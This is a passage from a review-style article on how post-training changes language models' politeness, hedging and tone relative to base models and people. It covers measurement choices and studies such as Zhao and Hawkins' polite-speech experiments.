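Researchers can either give both models the same prompt, which may suit only one of them, or give each model its usual format, which means the models differ in format as well as training. Yu and colleagues used the same prompt for both, a version of URIAL without the examples. Shapira and colleagues gave each model its usual format, then swapped the formats as a check. If a difference between the models appears under both approaches, the prompt is unlikely to explain it.

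### Reading probabilities or asking questions

With open weights, a researcher can measure how likely "wasn't terrible" is after *Ann said, "It* and compare it with the other seven phrases, without having the model generate an answer. The alternative is to ask the model what Ann would say.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, showed that reading a model's probabilities and asking it a question can give different results. For example, one can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote the fragment and ask which word should come next. In four experiments with six models, covering word prediction, plausibility and grammar, reading the probabilities nearly always gave the better result. The further a question departed from simple word prediction, the less its answers agreed with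 the probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. Post-training is largely practice in answering questions, so asking may favour the tuned model even where the base model's probabilities contain the same information.

Later results are less one-sided. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models take "the movie is good" to imply that it is not excellent. Asking the models directly gave better results than comparing sentence probabilities in nearly every condition, and the two measures correlated weakly, typically at 0.10 to 0.25. All the models were tuned. Two details of the design may also have favoured asking. The probability test compared "The movie is not excellent" with "The movie is excellent", and the longer sentence tends to be less probable regardless of what the model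 has understood. When the prompt offered both sentences, the implied one was option 1, so a model that tended to answer "1" would also have scored well. The length problem also applies to politeness tests that compare "wasn't terrible" with "was bad".

In *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation*, Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared five scoring methods on questions about topics such as irony, indirect speech and metaphor. The methods used the model's free answers, the probability of each full answer, the probability of each answer's label (A, B, C), the model's ratings, and the similarity of numerical representations. Label probabilities worked best for three of the four models, and free answers worked best for the fourth. The choice of method seemed to matter more for the weaker models. If a base model is weaker than its tuned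 version on such a task, the size of the gap between them could therefore depend on the scoring method.

Rescaled answer probabilities can mislead when a model gives the permitted answers little probability overall. Suppose a base model gives "accept" a probability of 0.02 and "reject" 0.01, with the other 0.97 spread over irrelevant tokens. Rescaled to sum to one, the two probabilities become 0.67 and 0.33, which makes the model look confident. Shapira and colleagues discard a pair of models if either puts, on average, less than 80 per cent of its probability on the permitted answers.

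Sampled answers depend on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the model draws answers according to its probabilities. At 0.5, which Yu and colleagues used, it in effect squares each token's probability before rescaling, which makes common choices more common. If people split 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent over four one-token answers, a model with the same probabilities would split about 68, 25, 6 and 1 per cent at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, it would always give the top answer. Sampling below temperature 1 can therefore make a model look more uniform than people even when its probabilities match theirs.

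### Measuring closeness to people

Suppose that people asked about a friend's poem split as follows, and that a base model and its tuned version give these invented probabilities:

| Answer | People | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It wasn't terrible" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| "It was bad" | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| "It was good" | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| "It was amazing" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |

The tuned model ranks the answers in the same order as people do, while the base model ties two of them. The *rank correlation*, which compares only order, is therefore a perfect 1 for the tuned model and 0.95 for the base model.

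Other measures take the sizes of the shares into account. With $h_k$ for the human share of answer $k$, $q_k$ for the model's probability and $K$ for the number of answers, three common ones are

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (q_k - h_k)^2 \qquad \text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |q_k - h_k| \qquad \text{LL} = \sum_k h_k \ln q_k$$

*Mean squared error* (MSE) gives the most weight to large misses. The tuned model's squared misses are 0.2209, 0.0784, 0.0196 and 0.0025, which average 0.080. *Total variation distance* (TV) is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. The *log-likelihood* (LL) measures, per person, how probable the model makes the answers people actually gave; values nearer zero are better. The next table adds a baseline model that gives every answer a probability of 0.25.

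| Measure | Base | Tuned | Know-nothing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.95 | 1.00 | undefined |
| Mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.019 | 0.080 | 0.029 |
| Total variation distance (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Log-likelihood (higher is better) | −1.31 | −∞ | −1.39 |
| Chance of agreeing with a random person | 27% | 49% | 25% |

The tuned model does worse than the uninformed baseline on squared error and total variation. Its log-likelihood is negative infinity because it gives zero probability to an answer that one person in twenty gave. Raising that probability to 0.001 brings the log-likelihood to −2.23, which is still the worst score. A perfect match to people's answers would score −1.14, and the amount by which a model falls short of that is its KL divergence from the human distribution.

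The bottom row shows the opposite. A sampled answer from the tuned model agrees with a randomly chosen person 49 per cent of the time, whereas two randomly chosen people agree only 37 per cent of the time. A test that counts agreements would therefore give the tuned model a higher score for human likeness than it would give a person.

Temperature explains most of the conflict. At a temperature of 5, the tuned model's probabilities flatten to about 0.54, 0.25, 0.22 and 0. At 0.2, the base model's sharpen to about 0.52, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.07. Both then have a squared error of about 0.003, roughly what you would expect between two groups of 100 people drawn from the same population. In this example, the models predict about equally well which answers people prefer, and differ mainly in how much probability they give the top one. That difference still matters to anyone who uses the model without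 adjusting its temperature, for instance to simulate a hundred of Bob's friends.

Studies often correlate model and human choices across many situations instead of within one. The usual Pearson correlation ignores any constant error, so a model that overstates the share of polite answers by 20 points in every situation could still have a correlation of 1.

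## Choosing among eight ways to give feedback

Zhao and Hawkins gave Ann's task to eleven language models, including four base models and their tuned versions. They kept the design of Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, which combines 13 contexts, four heart ratings and three goals into 156 scenarios. In another 52 scenarios, they left out the goal and asked only what the speaker would be most likely to say, for a total of 208.

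The prompt explains the heart scale, lists the eight phrases by number and tells the model to reply with one of them after the word "Answer:". Each model answered every scenario 30 times at temperature 1, so the repeated samples could stand in for different participants. A second version of the prompt gives the speaker a persona, such as a man from Boston with 19 years' experience as a teacher. The personas vary by race, gender, city, occupation and years of experience, with 3,150 possible combinations. Zhao and Hawkins hoped varied speakers would produce answers as varied as those of a crowd, though they did not expect these groups to differ in politeness.

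The personas made almost no difference. With or without them, a model chose a single phrase in most situations, whereas people spread their choices over several. The phrase was often sensible, at least for the larger models. For example, when a performance deserves zero hearts and the speaker wants to be both truthful and kind, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct favours "It wasn't terrible" over "It was bad", as people do.

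### Base and tuned models against people

Zhao and Hawkins compared each model with people by calculating how often it chose each of the eight phrases for each of the 12 combinations of goal and rating. This gives 96 proportions per model and 96 for people. The table shows the Spearman (rank) correlation, the Pearson correlation and the squared error for the prompt without personas. These numbers are the same in every version of the study, from a 2025 conference paper to a master's thesis of August 2026.

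| Base model → tuned version | Spearman | Pearson | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B → Instruct | 0.11 → 0.17 | −0.02 → −0.05 | 0.052 → 0.061 |
| Llama-3.1-70B → Instruct | 0.66 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.76 | 0.034 → 0.023 |
| Mixtral-8x7B → Instruct | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.36 → 0.29 | 0.043 → 0.080 |
| Qwen2.5-72B → Instruct | 0.65 → 0.66 | 0.71 → 0.78 | 0.028 → 0.033 |
| Llama-3.1-70B → Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.59 → 0.83 | 0.034 → 0.018 |

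The last row shows a second round of post-training applied to Llama-3.1-70B, so it is not an independent fifth pair. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is a later tuned model from Meta, and PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct*, a copy of Meta's description of the model, lists Llama-3.1-70B as its base. Zhao and Hawkins call this model the best of the open ones. It does have the best Pearson correlation and squared error among them, but Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has a higher Spearman correlation.

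Whether tuning appears to bring models closer to people depends on the measure. Among the four original pairs, every Spearman correlation rises a little after tuning, but squared error improves only for the 70B Llama. It gets worse for the other three pairs and nearly doubles for Mixtral. The pattern is the same with personas, except that Qwen's Spearman correlation falls slightly, from 0.66 to 0.64.

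A likely reason is that tuning concentrated the answers on fewer phrases, which costs little in a correlation and a lot in squared error. Zhao and Hawkins do not report concentration separately for base and tuned models, but one can partly recover it from their figures. Both sets of shares average one eighth, so

$$\text{MSE} = s_h^2 + s_q^2 - 2\,r\,s_h s_q$$

where $s_h$ and $s_q$ are the standard deviations of the human and the model shares, and $r$ is their Pearson correlation. For given values of $s_h$ and $r$, the error cannot be smaller than $s_h^2(1-r^2)$. The base Mixtral has an error of 0.043 and a correlation of 0.36, so $s_h^2$ is at most $0.043/(1-0.36^2)$, or about 0.05.

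$s_h^2$ is also the squared error of a model that gives all eight phrases equal shares, so the tuned Mixtral, at 0.080, and the tuned 8B Llama, at 0.061, are further from people's answers than a model that picks phrases at random. The same equation gives an $s_q$ of at most about 0.22 for the base Mixtral and at least about 0.25 for the tuned one. A model that always gave a single phrase in each situation would have an $s_q$ of 0.33. So tuning concentrated Mixtral's answers, often on phrases that people did not favour. The evidence for Qwen is less direct, but we would expect its higher Pearson correlation and larger error if tuning concentrated its answers more on roughly the right phrases.

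Zhao and Hawkins did not test whether the differences between base models and their tuned versions could be due to chance. A Spearman correlation of 0.7 over 96 independent pairs of values has a standard error of roughly 0.06, and these shares are not independent, since the eight in each situation add up to one. The 70B Llama's gain of 0.07 in correlation could easily be chance, and Qwen's gain of 0.01 is too small to interpret. Chance affects the squared errors less. Each human share is based on about 200 answers and each model share on 390, so chance variation in the answers should change the error by only about 0.001. Qwen's rise of 0.005 in squared error is probably real for these stories and this prompt, but it might not appear with a different prompt.

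Model size affects the correlations more than tuning does. From 8 to 70 billion parameters, the Spearman correlation rises from 0.11 to 0.66 for the base Llamas and from 0.17 to 0.73 for the tuned ones, while tuning raises no model's correlation by more than 0.07. The comparison is less clear for squared error. The larger tuned Llama's error is 0.038 lower than the smaller tuned Llama's, but tuning raises Mixtral's error by almost as much, 0.037.

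Llama is also the only family in the study with two sizes. Mixtral, whose effective size Zhao and Hawkins put at 13 billion parameters, falls between the small and large Llamas, but it comes from another company and had different training data. The 8B models often failed to do the multiple-choice task at all, so their near-zero correlations may reflect trouble with the answer format more than an inability to capture how people soften criticism. Reading the probability of each phrase directly would have helped separate the two problems.

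### When the speaker wants to be truthful, kind or both

The overall figures hide large differences between the goals. The next table gives the Pearson correlation for each one, again without personas.

| Base model → tuned version | Both | Kind | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B → Instruct | 0.05 → 0.10 | −0.09 → −0.15 | −0.03 → −0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-70B → Instruct | 0.66 → 0.92 | 0.79 → 0.88 | 0.36 → 0.46 |
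| Mixtral-8x7B → Instruct | 0.18 → 0.32 | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.19 → −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-72B → Instruct | 0.83 → 0.86 | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-70B → Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.66 → 0.92 | 0.79 → 0.88 | 0.36 → 0.70 |

Tuning helps most consistently when the speaker has to be both truthful and kind. The correlation for this combined goal rises in every row, from 0.66 to 0.92 for the 70B Llama. People use polite negation most under this goal, so the improvement comes where plain praise or plain criticism works least well. With personas, the correlation still rises for both Llamas and Qwen but does not change for Mixtral.

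Under the kind goal, the responses of base models with 70 billion parameters or more were already close to people's, and tuning changed little. Under the informative goal, tuning improved both large models, Qwen more than the first tuned Llama, but eliminated the little correlation Mixtral had.

Zhao and Hawkins also found that models matched people less well under the informative goal than under the kind goal. People who want to be informative about a poor performance often choose "It was bad", while models sometimes use softer phrases. They suggest this is because developers train models to be "helpful and harmless". That is plausible, since an assistant that has learned to avoid upsetting users might keep doing so when the story calls for bluntness. If post-training is responsible, the gap between the two goals should be smaller in the base models.

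Only Mixtral behaves as the explanation predicts. Its correlation is lower under the informative goal than under the kind one, and tuning widens this gap from 0.44 to 0.70. The gap barely changes for Llama-3.1-70B (0.43 to 0.42), though it is only 0.18 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and it shrinks for Qwen (0.38 to 0.19). The prompt with personas gives similar results, with a slight increase for Llama-3.1-70B (0.42 to 0.45), a decrease for Qwen (0.26 to 0.19) and a large increase for Mixtral (0.51 to 0.94).

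The explanation could still hold if the base models had already learned an assistant's caution from their pretraining data. That is possible for Qwen, since Alibaba mixes instructions into pretraining, and the prompt addresses the base models as if they were assistants. But it would not explain why further training as an assistant narrowed Qwen's gap.

The gap also depends on the choice of correlation. By Pearson correlation, eight of the eleven models do worse under the informative goal than under the kind one. By Spearman correlation, eight of the eleven do *better* under it, including GPT-4o and all the open models above 8 billion parameters. Even the direction of the change after tuning can flip:

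| Informative goal, base → tuned | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.36 → 0.46 | 0.69 → 0.86 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.19 → −0.08 | 0.46 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.69 → 0.64 |

Each goal has 32 shares, and many are close to zero. For example, hardly anyone would call a three-heart cello solo "terrible". The Pearson correlation depends mainly on the few popular phrases, while the Spearman correlation gives equal weight to the order of the unpopular ones. The tuned Mixtral seems to give low shares to roughly the right phrases but to put most of its answers on the wrong likely one. The popular phrases matter more for the question of over-softening, so the Pearson figures are probably the better guide.

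Neither correlation measures softness, because a model harsher than people would lose correlation just as a gentler one would. A direct test would count how often each model, before and after tuning, chooses "It was bad" and how often "It wasn't terrible" for zero-heart work when the goal is to inform. Zhao and Hawkins plot the choices phrase by phrase only for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, not for its base model, but they have released their data and code, so anyone could do the count. For now, the paired results give the helpful-and-harmless explanation some support in Mixtral and very little in the two larger families.

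### Answers without a stated goal

Most users who ask for an opinion on a poem do not tell the assistant how to balance truth and kindness. The 52 scenarios without a goal come closer to this situation. Yoon and colleagues had no such condition, so there are no human choices among the eight phrases to compare with. Zhao and Hawkins instead compared each model's answers with its own answers under the three explicit goals, to see which of them it behaves like by default. These are the Spearman correlations:

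| Base model → tuned version | Like "both" | Like "informative" | Like "kind" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B → Instruct | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.86 → 0.75 | 0.71 → 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-70B → Instruct | 0.86 → 0.74 | 0.58 → 0.75 | 0.57 → 0.53 |
| Mixtral-8x7B → Instruct | 0.74 → 0.54 | 0.83 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-72B → Instruct | 0.83 → 0.63 | 0.75 → 0.55 | 0.73 → 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-70B → Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.86 → 0.80 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.57 → 0.40 |

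Seven of the eleven models behave most as they do under the combined goal. Zhao and Hawkins note that this fits a general instruction to be helpful (which they equate with informative) and harmless (which they equate with socially appropriate). That link is doubtful because Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B were already closest to the combined goal before post-training, and by this measure they were closer to it than their tuned versions are. Human-written text may be enough to teach a model that people giving opinions usually try to be both honest and kind.

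Tuning did change the 70B Llama's default. Its no-goal answers came to resemble its informative answers more, from 0.58 to 0.75, and ended up equally close to the informative and combined goals. The increase also appears in the Pearson correlation (0.48 to 0.67) and, more weakly, with personas. In both Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, the resemblance to the kind goal fell or stayed the same after tuning, whichever correlation or prompt one uses. If post-training had taught these models to flatter by default, one would expect that resemblance to increase.

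These correlations are ambiguous because tuning can change a model's answers under the explicit goals as well as its default answers. A model that ignored the goal would give the same answers in all four conditions, so its correlations would all be close to one. The base Qwen, with correlations of 0.83, 0.75 and 0.73, may partly ignore the goal. After tuning, all three drop by about 0.2, which may mean that the default changed or that the tuned model distinguishes more sharply between the goals. The 8B Llamas' high correlations are even harder to interpret because both models did so badly on the task.

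In the 2025 conference version, *Polite Speech Generation in Humans and Language Models*, Zhao and Hawkins left the 8B Llamas and Mixtral out of this analysis for that reason. They concluded that it is difficult to say which goals the models pursue when nobody specifies one. Their caution seems right even for the strongest models. GPT-4o's default answers have a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with its informative answers, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.64, against 0.59 for the combined goal. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's default answers are closest to the combined goal by Spearman correlation but to the informative goal by Pearson (0.92 against 0.83). When the speakers have personas, its Pearson correlation is slightly higher for the combined goal.

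## Writing feedback and replies freely

Zhao and Hawkins ran a second experiment without the menu of eight phrases. They kept the 208 scenarios and asked 156 people in the United States and Britain to type what the speaker would say. Each person answered four scenarios, which gave three human answers to every scenario. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also answered every scenario, once each at temperature 0. Zhao and Hawkins prompted the models to be as brief as possible, so that their answers would be about as long as people's.

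In one story, Jenny asks Karen what she thought of her poem. Karen would give it zero hearts and wants to be both truthful and kind. One participant wrote, "You are talented. Put in more effort and it will be superb." A model wrote "I loved the effort you put into your poem", mentioned "a lot of potential", and added that "the rhythm and flow could use some improvement". In another version, Karen would give the poem two hearts and wants to be informative. A participant wrote "I think your poem has merit and it's pretty good", and a model wrote "I liked most of it but there's definitely room for improvement". In both cases the model's answer is more critical, but it also does more to soften the criticism.

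People and models rarely used polite negation when they could write anything. Of their 1,248 answers, 527 judged the work with one of the four adjectives from the menu, and only 35 of those (under 3 per cent of all answers) used a negated form such as "wasn't terrible", mostly for work worth zero or one heart. Yoon and colleagues' experiment explains a real choice, but people seldom make it when they aren't choosing from a menu.

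### Which answers people preferred

Another 156 people judged the answers. Each saw four scenarios and, in one of the tasks, chose between a human answer and a model's. They picked the model's answer 66 per cent of the time. The preference was strongest when the speaker wanted to be informative (72 per cent) and weakest when the scenario specified no goal (58 per cent).

In other trials, evaluators chose between an answer written for the goal in the story and one written for a different goal. They picked the matching answer 66 per cent of the time when people had written both, and 75 per cent when a model had. When the answers differed in the number of hearts they were written for, evaluators picked the matching one 71 per cent of the time for people and 76 per cent for models. This suggests that the models adapted their replies to both the goal and the number of hearts.

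The models may have exaggerated when they adjusted their answers to the speaker's goal. Zhao and Hawkins trained simple classifiers to guess that goal from the answer alone. The best one was right about 70 per cent of the time for the models' answers and about 40 per cent for people's, where chance would be 25 per cent. Zhao and Hawkins take this as a sign that the models use more stereotyped strategies than people do. If so, some of the evaluators' success in matching the models' answers to goals reflects the models' exaggeration rather than finer judgment.

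A classifier could also tell human answers from models' answers with about 83 per cent accuracy. People wrote "awesome" and "great" where models more often wrote "fabulous" and "excellent". The experiment does not show why evaluators preferred the models' answers.

### Hedges on good work

Zhao and Hawkins labelled the kinds of politeness in the answers using Brown and Levinson's strategies and a few additions from a 2013 list by Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked every polite word or phrase and assigned up to three strategies to each. The researchers then checked all the labels by hand and changed those they thought wrong.

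Both people and models relied mostly on positive and negative politeness, and both used more positive politeness as the work got better. But people used less negative politeness for good work, while the models kept hedging. The difference was clearest when the work deserved two or three hearts and the speaker wanted to be informative. Zhao and Hawkins suggest that training may have taught the models more to avoid imposing on people than to affirm them. They worry that a listener could take hedged praise to mean the work is worse than the speaker thinks.

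The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the overall difference here. It averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint and is zero when they are identical. The table compares it with other distances from the same analysis.

| Strategies compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| People's answers and models' answers | 0.023 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | 0.008 |
| GPT-4.1's labels and Claude's labels | 0.045 |
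| GPT-4.1's labels and the corrected labels | 0.073 |
| Informative goal and kind goal | 0.180 |
| Zero hearts and three hearts | 0.286 |

Randomly shuffling the answers between people and models gives a distance of about 0.006, so the 0.023 is very unlikely to be chance. But it is small, and the speaker's goal and the quality of the work changed the mix of strategies far more than whether a person or a model was writing. The 0.023 also pools all goals and ratings, so it does not directly test the claim about good work, which is based on a plot of the strategies at each rating.

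The labels are the weakest part of the analysis. The two annotating models' labels for the same answers differed by 0.045, about twice the difference between people and models. The researchers corrected the labels by hand, which helps, but they started from the models' suggestions and kept the models' labels for words that might or might not be polite. They acknowledge that other researchers could label many cases differently, but no separate group of human coders labelled the answers to measure how often this would happen.

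Some of their rules may inflate the count of negative politeness. They always counted "could" and "would" as negative politeness, and sometimes counted the same word as a hedge too. This means they counted the "could" in "could use some improvement" as a distancing form, though "could use" is closer to "needs". They also classed "In my expert opinion, your painting is fabulous" as deference, a form of negative politeness, though most painters wouldn't find it distant.

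Another, simpler explanation for the hedges is that models may suggest more improvements to good work than people do. A two-heart poem is good but not perfect, so a speaker who wants to be accurate has a reason to mention what is missing. In the example above, the model did this and the person did not. Suggestions threaten negative face, so speakers tend to hedge them. If models make more suggestions, they will use more negative politeness even if they praise as warmly as people do. Counting hedges on compliments separately from hedges on suggestions would distinguish the two explanations.

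All three models in this experiment were tuned. The pattern could come from preference training, from the pretraining text, which contains many carefully worded reviews, or from the instruction to be concise. To attribute it to post-training, someone would have to give a base model the same stories and label its answers the same way.

### Continuing other people's texts

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) also compared free writing from base and tuned models, though not feedback to a friend. The researchers used 12,000 English texts from academic writing, news, fiction, blogs, speech, and television and film scripts. They gave each model roughly the first 500 words of each text and compared its continuation with the next 500 words of the original. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters.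 The researchers excluded texts for which any model refused or gave an unusable answer, which left 8,290.

The researchers counted 66 features of grammar and wording that the linguist Douglas Biber used to describe how speech and writing vary. The next table lists those most closely related to tone and formality. The model columns show each model's rate as a percentage of the human rate, so 100 per cent means the two rates are equal.

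| Feature | People, per 1,000 tokens | Llama 3 8B, base → tuned | Llama 3 70B, base → tuned | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges ("almost", "something like") | 1.3 | 89% → 62% | 92% → 67% | 63% |
| Downtoners ("slightly", "barely") | 1.9 | 68% → 60% | 73% → 57% | 118% |
| Amplifiers ("absolutely", "extremely") | 2.1 | 85% → 40% | 85% → 45% | 46% |
| Emphatics ("really", "a lot") | 9.2 | 76% → 97% | 75% → 98% | 68% |
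| Possibility modals ("could", "might") | 5.7 | 99% → 111% | 99% → 116% | 104% |
| Contractions ("can't") | 18.1 | 142% → 141% | 129% → 139% | 60% |
| First-person pronouns | 35.3 | 136% → 111% | 127% → 108% | 62% |
| Second-person pronouns | 15.7 | 118% → 77% | 110% → 81% | 52% |
| Nominalisations ("development") | 14.6 | 88% → 145% | 91% → 151% | 214% |

Reinhart and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes the writing less human and pushes it towards a dense, noun-heavy style. Nominalisations increase greatly, while the changes in tone are less uniform and hard to describe as either warmer or colder. Tuning moved both Llamas further from human rates of hedges, downtoners, amplifiers, modals and second-person pronouns, but closer to human rates of emphatics and first-person pronouns. The tuned Llamas wrote "really" about as often as people did, but used words like "extremely" less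 than half as often.

The low rate of hedges does not necessarily contradict Zhao and Hawkins, who also studied GPT-4o, because the counts measure different things. Biber's category covers a short list of phrases wherever they occur, including the "almost" in "almost nine o'clock", whereas Zhao and Hawkins looked for any wording that softened an opinion. Continuing a news article also gives a writer little reason to protect anyone's face. GPT-4o may hedge too much when it reviews someone's painting and too little when it continues a podcast, a difference that an overall hedging rate would hide.

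The evidence on harsh language is clearer. The tuned 70B Llama used "horrible" and a common obscenity each at less than 1 per cent of the human rate. The base model used each at 5 per cent of the human rate or more, since neither is among the ten words it most underuses. Post-training thus seems to have removed much of the vocabulary people use for blunt condemnation. The effect on hostile text may be larger, since the researchers had to drop texts that a model refused to continue, and models presumably refuse offensive texts more often.

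Whether tuned text is easier to recognise than base-model text depends on the classifier. Reinhart and colleagues trained classifiers on this collection and tested them on another. A logistic regression, which adds up the evidence from each feature, distinguished people from the base models about 75 per cent of the time and from the tuned models 90 to 92 per cent of the time. A random forest, which can also use combinations of features, was right 94 to 95 per cent of the time for both. So the base models use each feature about as often as people do, but combine the features differently.

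Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, found a similar contrast in a much larger pair, Llama 3.1 405B and its tuned version. They also asked models to continue 500-word openings of contemporary British texts, and placed the results on Biber's broader scales, one of which runs from "involved" writing (informal and interactive) to "informational" writing. The base Llama matched the originals best of all the models. On average, its text differed from the human text about as much as the first and second parts of the originals differed from each other. Most other models produced more informational text than the originals.

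The tuned 405B Llama failed on some texts, and its continuations of those texts clustered far toward the informational end, so its average does not describe a steady shift in tone. The prompts also differed: the base model received only the text, while the tuned models needed an instruction to continue it because they otherwise tended to summarise or evaluate it. Instructions can change style considerably by themselves. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long default instructions that ChatGPT used, its style moved away from its earlier output and closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Some of what users recognise as an assistant's manner may therefore come from the developer's standing instructions rather than the weights.

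The detached style also appears in text people write with an assistant's help. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with language models contained about half as many pronouns as essays people wrote themselves. That finding fits GPT-4o, which had low pronoun rates, better than the tuned Llamas, which used slightly more first-person pronouns than people did.

### Replying to strangers online

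Social media replies are closer to conversation, and many of them are rude. For *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit's politics forum. Each prompt described a user to imitate, based on that user's earlier replies. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to tell the models' replies from human ones. Random guessing would be right half the time.

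The detector was right at least 85 per cent of the time for every model on every platform. The base models from the Llama, Mistral and Apertus families were the hardest to detect. The base Llama with 70 billion parameters was no harder to detect than smaller models. Only Llama 3.1 8B and its tuned version form an exact pair. The two Mistral 7B models come from different releases (0.1 for the base model and 0.2 for the tuned one), and the other five models had no base or tuned counterpart in the study.

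A second classifier used measurable features, such as word count and emoji, to show what distinguished the models' text from human text. A toxicity score was among the most useful features for nearly all models on all three platforms. Importance scores show only that a feature separates the two groups, not which group has more of it. The toxicity result probably means that the models were too mild for a politics forum, and the rarity of "horrible" in the tuned Llama's text also suggests this.

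Base models were not clearly better at expressing emotion, however. Pagan and colleagues compared how often people and models used words from 194 topics, including affection, optimism, and positive and negative emotion. The base Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus were relatively hard to detect, but they were among the models that differed from people on the most topics. A base model can evidently resemble a forum user in length, spelling and punctuation but not in emotional content. Being harder to detect is therefore weak evidence that a model's replies are as warm or as hostile as people's.

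The tuned models' disadvantage also shrank with better prompts. Adding ten of the user's earlier replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding related posts by the same user lowered it by another 2 to 10. Tuned models gained more than base models from the full set of improvements, which for the tuned models included further training on the users' replies. With the best set-up for each model, the base models were almost always still the hardest to detect, with classifier accuracy at roughly 75 to 85 per cent. Part of what post-training adds seems to be a default manner that examples can override. Tone was harder to fix than format, since on X and Reddit the toxicity score became more important relative to the other features after these improvements, while hashtags and emoji became less important.

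All of these open models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), which reports two experiments with more than 3,800 human interrogators, found that GPT-5's answers were harder to tell from human ones than GPT-4's were. Both models are tuned, so later tuned models can evidently come closer to human writing than earlier ones. Each may still be further from human writing than its own base model, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

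### A Mandarin habit, from base models to commercial ones

Tuned open and commercial models can also differ from people in opposite directions. In Reinhart and colleagues' counts, the tuned Llama models used about 40 per cent more contractions than people, while GPT-4o used 40 per cent fewer. Judged by that feature alone, post-training would appear to make the Llama models informal and GPT-4o formal.

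*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found a wider split in the use of a Mandarin construction, *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"). Chinese readers often complain that chatbots use it to reject views that nobody holds. Like a hedge, it is useful in some contexts and superfluous in others, though it is not a politeness device. The study follows its use through several stages of training.

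The researchers gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4.1, and to 12 open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The open models came from five families, each with a base and an SFT version. Two families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, also had a DPO version. For comparison, they counted the construction in Chinese texts written by people, such as forum answers and student essays.

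| Writers | Uses per 10,000 Chinese characters |
|---|---|
| 12 open models | 0 to 1.41, with ten below 0.5 |
| People | 0.94 |
| Five commercial models | 2.38 to 8.68 |

Within the open families, the rate rose at all seven steps from base to SFT or from SFT to DPO. For Tülu 3, DPO added about eight times as much as SFT had. Since most of these models used the construction less often than people did, the increases generally brought them closer to the human rate. The commercial models used it at 2.5 to 9.2 times the human rate. Something in their training seems to have raised the rate well past the human level, an effect that a study of only the open models would miss.

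The increases in the open models are less certain than their consistency suggests. Without the answers cut off by the length limit, OLMo 2's rate falls from base to SFT instead of rising. Much of the rate for Xiaomi's MiMo comes from repetition in a few answers. The human rate is based on only 38 uses, in answers to different prompts. The sampling error from so few uses matters for the comparison with the open models but could not explain a ninefold difference.

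Peng and colleagues also looked for the cause in the preference data that Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 learned from. The preferred answers contained the construction more often than the rejected ones, by 15 per cent for Tülu 3 and 27 per cent for OLMo 2. After they adjusted for answer length and the share of Chinese text, the difference disappeared in Tülu 3 and was too small to distinguish from chance in OLMo 2. The data may still have encouraged the habit indirectly, for instance by favouring longer answers, but there is no sign that the annotators picked answers because of the construction.

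The study also does not show which part of the commercial models' training is responsible. These models are newer than the open ones, and their pretraining data was different and may already have contained much chatbot text. Peng and colleagues did not test the commercial models' base versions. A comparison of two small Llama models could therefore find that post-training has little effect on hedged praise, or even brings it closer to human levels, while the assistants that most people use still hedge more than a friend would.

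## How preference training shifts the balance between truth and kindness

Comparing models before and after post-training can't show when the balance between truth and kindness changed, or which of the developer's choices changed it. In *Inside you are many wolves*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the last part of the training themselves, tested the models at regular intervals and fitted Yoon and colleagues' equations to the answers. They published the final version in 2026 as *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*.

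### Eight training runs

The eight runs combine two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two training methods (DPO and PPO) and two preference datasets. One dataset is a cleaned version of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which people compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The other, UltraFeedback, covers a wider range of instructions and has synthetic preferences.

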